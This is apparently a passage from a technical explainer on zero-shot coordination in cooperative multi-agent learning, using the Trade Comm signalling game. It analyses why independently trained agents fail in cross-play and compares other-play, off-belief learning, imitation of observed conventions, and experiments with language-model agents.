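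Suppose each run ends at one of the best joint policies, with all of them equally likely. Player 1 from the first run sends its word for the item it holds. Player 2 from the second run interprets the word using the code of its own former partner. With I items and I words, that code is equally likely to give the word any of the I meanings, so player 2 reads it correctly with probability 1/I. Player 1 reads the reply correctly with probability 1/I for the same reason. The codes for the two directions are independent, and both readings must be right, so the pair earns on average

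1/I × 1/I = 1/I².

This is no better than guessing, although each run scored 1 in training.

The formula holds in the two-item game. The game has eight best joint policies, so there are 64 ways to pair player 1 from one run with player 2 from another.

| Player 1's code in the two runs | Player 2's code in the two runs | Combinations | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Any | 32 | 0 |
| Same | Different after both of player 1's words | 8 | 0 |
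| Same | Same after one word only | 16 | 1/2 |
| Same | Same after both words | 8 | 1 |

The average is (16 × 1/2 + 8 × 1)/64 = 1/4, which is 1/I² for two items. In 40 of the 64 combinations, the players never trade.

The average doubles to 2/I² if each run uses a single code in both directions. The trade then succeeds if the two runs' codes agree on both players' items. The players hold the same item with probability 1/I, and the codes then agree on it with probability 1/I. When the players hold different items, the codes agree on both with probability 1/(I(I − 1)). Each case adds 1/I² to the average.

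All of this assumes that training favours no particular code. Two runs of a program that always breaks ties the same way could learn the same code and score 1 in cross-play. None of the Trade Comm experiments described above measured cross-play, so nobody seems to know how close real learners come to 1/I².

### Why better training does not close the gap

Training rewards any code that both players share, and every perfect code gets the same score. CAPI's two players agree because they use the same learned program, but a second training run may produce a different one. A correlation device helps only players who observe the same device. Rewards for speaking clearly and listening are equally high for every perfect code. Garrido-Merchán writes that treating a common-payoff game as one decision problem over joint actions preserves the best value but loses information about which optimum each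 agent will choose.

Better training can widen the gap between training and cross-play scores. Agents from two runs that end at random silent conventions also have an expected cross-play score of 1/I², because two random pairings of the items agree on one item on average. In the twelve-item game, moving from a silent convention to a perfect code therefore raises the training score from 1/12 to 1 but leaves the expected cross-play score at 1/144.

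Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents to play Hanabi with the simplified action decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took this as "play your second card". Training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores either.

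### Other-play: practising with relabelled partners

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" proposes *other-play* as a remedy. The method targets *zero-shot coordination*, which means playing well with a new partner without practicing together. The paper illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separately trained agents match only one time in nine. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one a stranger can identify from the rewards.

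Other-play finds such choices by shuffling labels that make no difference to the rules. In each training episode, it gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game. The policy π therefore has to do well on

average over relabellings φ of J(π1, φ(π2)),

where J is the expected payoff and φ(π2) is player 2's policy after relabelling. An agreement that depends on arbitrary labels no longer pays, because the partner's labels keep changing.

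What this does to Trade Comm depends on which labels the shuffle keeps together.

| What the relabelling preserves | Best policy under other-play | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No link between the two piles of items, or between items and words | Offer your own item and guess | 1/I² |
| The link between items of the same kind in both piles | Ask for the kind of item you hold | 1/I |
| The link between each item and a word with the same label | Send the word that matches your item | 1 |

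In the first case, player 1's word reaches player 2 under a random relabelling, so even a perfect code conveys no information. Each player's request for the other's item is right with probability 1/I, whatever the policy. Other-play closes the gap between the training and cross-play scores here by lowering the training score to 1/I², not by raising the cross-play score.

In the second case, the players can recognise when items in the two piles are the same kind. A player who holds an apple can ask for an apple without any further agreement, and this succeeds whenever both players hold the same kind. No policy can do better, because the words still carry no information about the items.

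Which of these two cases applies depends on how symmetry is defined. The original version of other-play relabels both players' items in the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition that lets the relabelling differ between players. Trade Comm's reward formula never compares items across the two piles, so under the broader definition each pile can be shuffled separately, which leaves only 1/I².

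The third case applies if the words are themselves "apple", "book" and "cup", and the shuffle moves each item together with its word. A player who sends "apple" for the apple is then following a rule that survives every relabelling. With four or more items, this is the only perfect code that does. With two items, "name the item you do not hold" survives too, and an agent trained on that rule can't trade with one trained on the obvious rule. (With three items, player 1's code is settled, but player 2 could still name the third item whenever the two players hold different ones.)

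Ties of this kind are a general weakness of other-play. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two agents choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both rules are optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will not match one that switches. The researchers fixed this by training up to 32 policies in each run and choosing the one that scored highest on a shared random function. They considered the fix unsatisfying because it still requires an arbitrary agreement on which function to use.

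A designer also has to tell the algorithm which relabellings to use, a limitation that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still lists. On Trade Comm this choice largely determines the outcome, because the rules don't connect any word to any item. A designer who tells the algorithm to keep the item "apple" and the word "apple" together has already supplied most of the communication code.

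### Off-belief learning: reading actions without a code

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents another approach, which needs no list of symmetries. Each agent chooses the best action assuming that all past actions came from a fixed starting policy and all future ones will come from the policy being learned. If the starting policy acts at random, an agent can't infer a partner's private information from the partner's choices and can use only what the rules reveal. For any starting policy and any positive level of randomness in the choice of actions, the method has exactly one solution, so separate runs should reach the same policy.

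In one small game, Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a barrier, but Bob cannot. Alice can switch on a light for Bob without losing points, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1. If the game continues, the pair gains 10 if Bob names the animal correctly, loses 10 if he names the wrong one, and gains half a point if he opts out. Agents trained by self-play used the light and scored 10 with their own partners, but in cross-play they scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Alice removed the barrier and the pair reliably scored 5.

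In Trade Comm, a random starting policy sends every word equally often whatever item the player holds, so the listener learns nothing from the words and the speaker has no reason to prefer one. The method also requires players to act one at a time, which the designer can arrange by ordering the two requests and hiding the first from player 2. Each player then learns to offer its own item and guess the other's, which earns 1/I² in both training and cross-play. Restarting from this policy changes nothing, because it also sends words at random.

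If the starting policy instead sends the word that matches its item and requests items at random, the learner interprets each word as the matching item and ends with a perfect code. But all designers would have to agree on that starting policy, which amounts to agreeing on the code.

Both methods do much better in Hanabi, where hints are informative even without a code. The table shows average two-player scores. The last column gives scores with a partner that imitates recorded human games.

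| Method | With training partner | Cross-play | With human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, one level | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The simplified action decoder used a different network design, so its row is only roughly comparable. The score at the first level of off-belief learning measures how many points hints are worth without any code, and later levels add conventions that separate runs can reproduce. The same procedure cannot build conventions in Trade Comm, because messages there carry no information without a code.

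The 2020 study also had 20 members of a board game club each play Hanabi with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

### Learning a code that others already use

A newcomer who joins an established group doesn't have to deduce a code from the rules if it can watch the group play. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined self-play with a small amount of imitation. Their agents maximise

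reward in self-play + λ × Σ log(probability of each observed action),

where the sum covers a few recorded situations and what a member of the group did in each. The weight λ sets how strongly the agent imitates. Self-play teaches the agent how to play well, while the recordings steer it towards the group's convention.

One test resembles half of Trade Comm. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols. Agents trained separately did poorly when paired. A speaker could learn the group's code from the recordings alone, since it only had to copy three symbols. A listener also had to learn how to move, and imitation alone failed badly. With self-play added, fairly few recordings were enough for the listener too.

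In a traffic game with ten agents, 20 recorded actions were enough for a newcomer to learn which side of the road to drive on. Recordings also helped agents escape a poor equilibrium in a stag hunt. Self-play did not lead to joint hunting in any run, but agents who had recordings of hunters often learned to hunt with them.

This approach suits Trade Comm well because it doesn't require the code to follow from the rules. With twelve items, an observer needs to see the words for eleven of them and can work out the last by elimination. If items are dealt at random, a given player will have held eleven different ones after about 25 rounds on average. The recordings must show each player's item as well as its word, since the words alone don't show what they mean. The observer needs more rounds if player 2 changes its code depending on what it hears. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not test Trade Comm,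 and their method assumes that a group with a working code already exists.

### Do language models share a code?

Language models learn from largely similar text, so they may already share habits that could serve as a code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a range of small cooperative games, though not on Trade Comm. Some agents chose each action in response to a text prompt, while others wrote a program in advance that could play either role. The agents were told that they would play with independent partners.

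The table shows average scores for programs written by five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The first game is the one with the cat and the dog. The other two are versions of game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, in which a safe action scores 8 and a code scores 10.

| Game | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
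|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Game E, changed to have two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Game E, original with one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

The second row shows that models can share a code without agreeing on one beforehand. Different models almost always matched the actions to the cards in order, A with card 1 and C with card 2. Agents trained with other-play or off-belief learning can't use the order of labels, so they would take the safe payoff of 8.

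The same habit did harm in the original game E, where the best code reverses the order of the labels. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the order of the labels, so scores were lower even though a unique best code should have made coordination easier.

In the cat and dog game, more than one way of matching the bulb to the animals seemed natural. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant the cat. Even programs written by the same model didn't always use the same convention. Pairs of programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10, while pairs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. Language can matter too, because dog comes before cat alphabetically in German (*Hund* and *Katze*).

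The same confusion could arise in Trade Comm with an apple, a book and a cup. If the words are listed as "red", "green" and "blue", one model might match them to the items in that order, while another might sort them alphabetically first. Only "green" would then mean the same item, the book, in both codes. The players would trade successfully only when both hold a book, which happens in one of the nine possible deals, so they would do no better than guessing. If the words were "apple", "book" and "cup", the models would probably settle on the same code at once.

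A test with shared labels supports this. It used a game from *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), in which one player shows a card to tell the other which card to pick, and the cards share features. Agents that chose each action from a prompt did about as well as people. Agents that wrote programs did poorly because they relied on sorting or on card positions.

Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself did not help. In the cat and dog game, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5% when told this, and otherwise switched on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information. More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the barrier to removing it 74% of the time. Newer models are now available and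 may behave differently.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all agents the same short instructions to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one. In a test with four models choosing actions from prompts, every pairing scored the safe 5 in the cat and dog game. In Trade Comm, which has no safe alternative, these instructions would rule out most codes and leave the players guessing. They also did harm when agents had ten rounds to develop a code together. Paired with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the instructions and 50 with them.

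In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also blame competing conventions for unstable teams of language models. They prove that if a team has two equilibria and keeps choosing the worse one, its total loss grows in proportion to the time it plays. The proof assumes that the bad choices persist and doesn't show how often models make them. Their remedy rewards randomness in the agents' choices strongly enough to leave only one equilibrium. It improved accuracy on reasoning and planning tasks by 4.3 percentage points when used to adjust prompts and by 8.5 when used to adjust the models.

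However, a single equilibrium would not give Trade Comm players a code if the method treats all words alike. Relabelling the words in an equilibrium then also gives an equilibrium, so if there is only one, it must stay the same under every relabelling, and its words can't carry any information. The method could select a code only if its settings or the models' existing habits already favoured certain words.

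### When one designer controls both agents

A designer who trains both players can avoid this problem by taking them from the same run. Sokota's definition of decentralized control assumes such a designer, so a perfect score in training is a complete solution under that definition. Cross-play would be an unfair test of such a solution, because if nothing links words to items, even ideal players with no prior agreement can't earn more than a small fraction of the maximum.

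The objection no longer holds when the partners come from different sources. Hu, Lerer and colleagues have in mind self-driving cars from several companies that meet in traffic, and agents that work with people. A single designer can have the same problem after retraining one player and leaving the other in service, but can easily fix it by training the new player with the old one as a fixed partner.

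Separate companies could also solve Trade Comm by agreeing on a rule, such as using the third word for the third item. This works because they know the game in advance. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* considers designers who have to choose a learning method before they know which games their agents will face, so they can't agree on a rule for each one.
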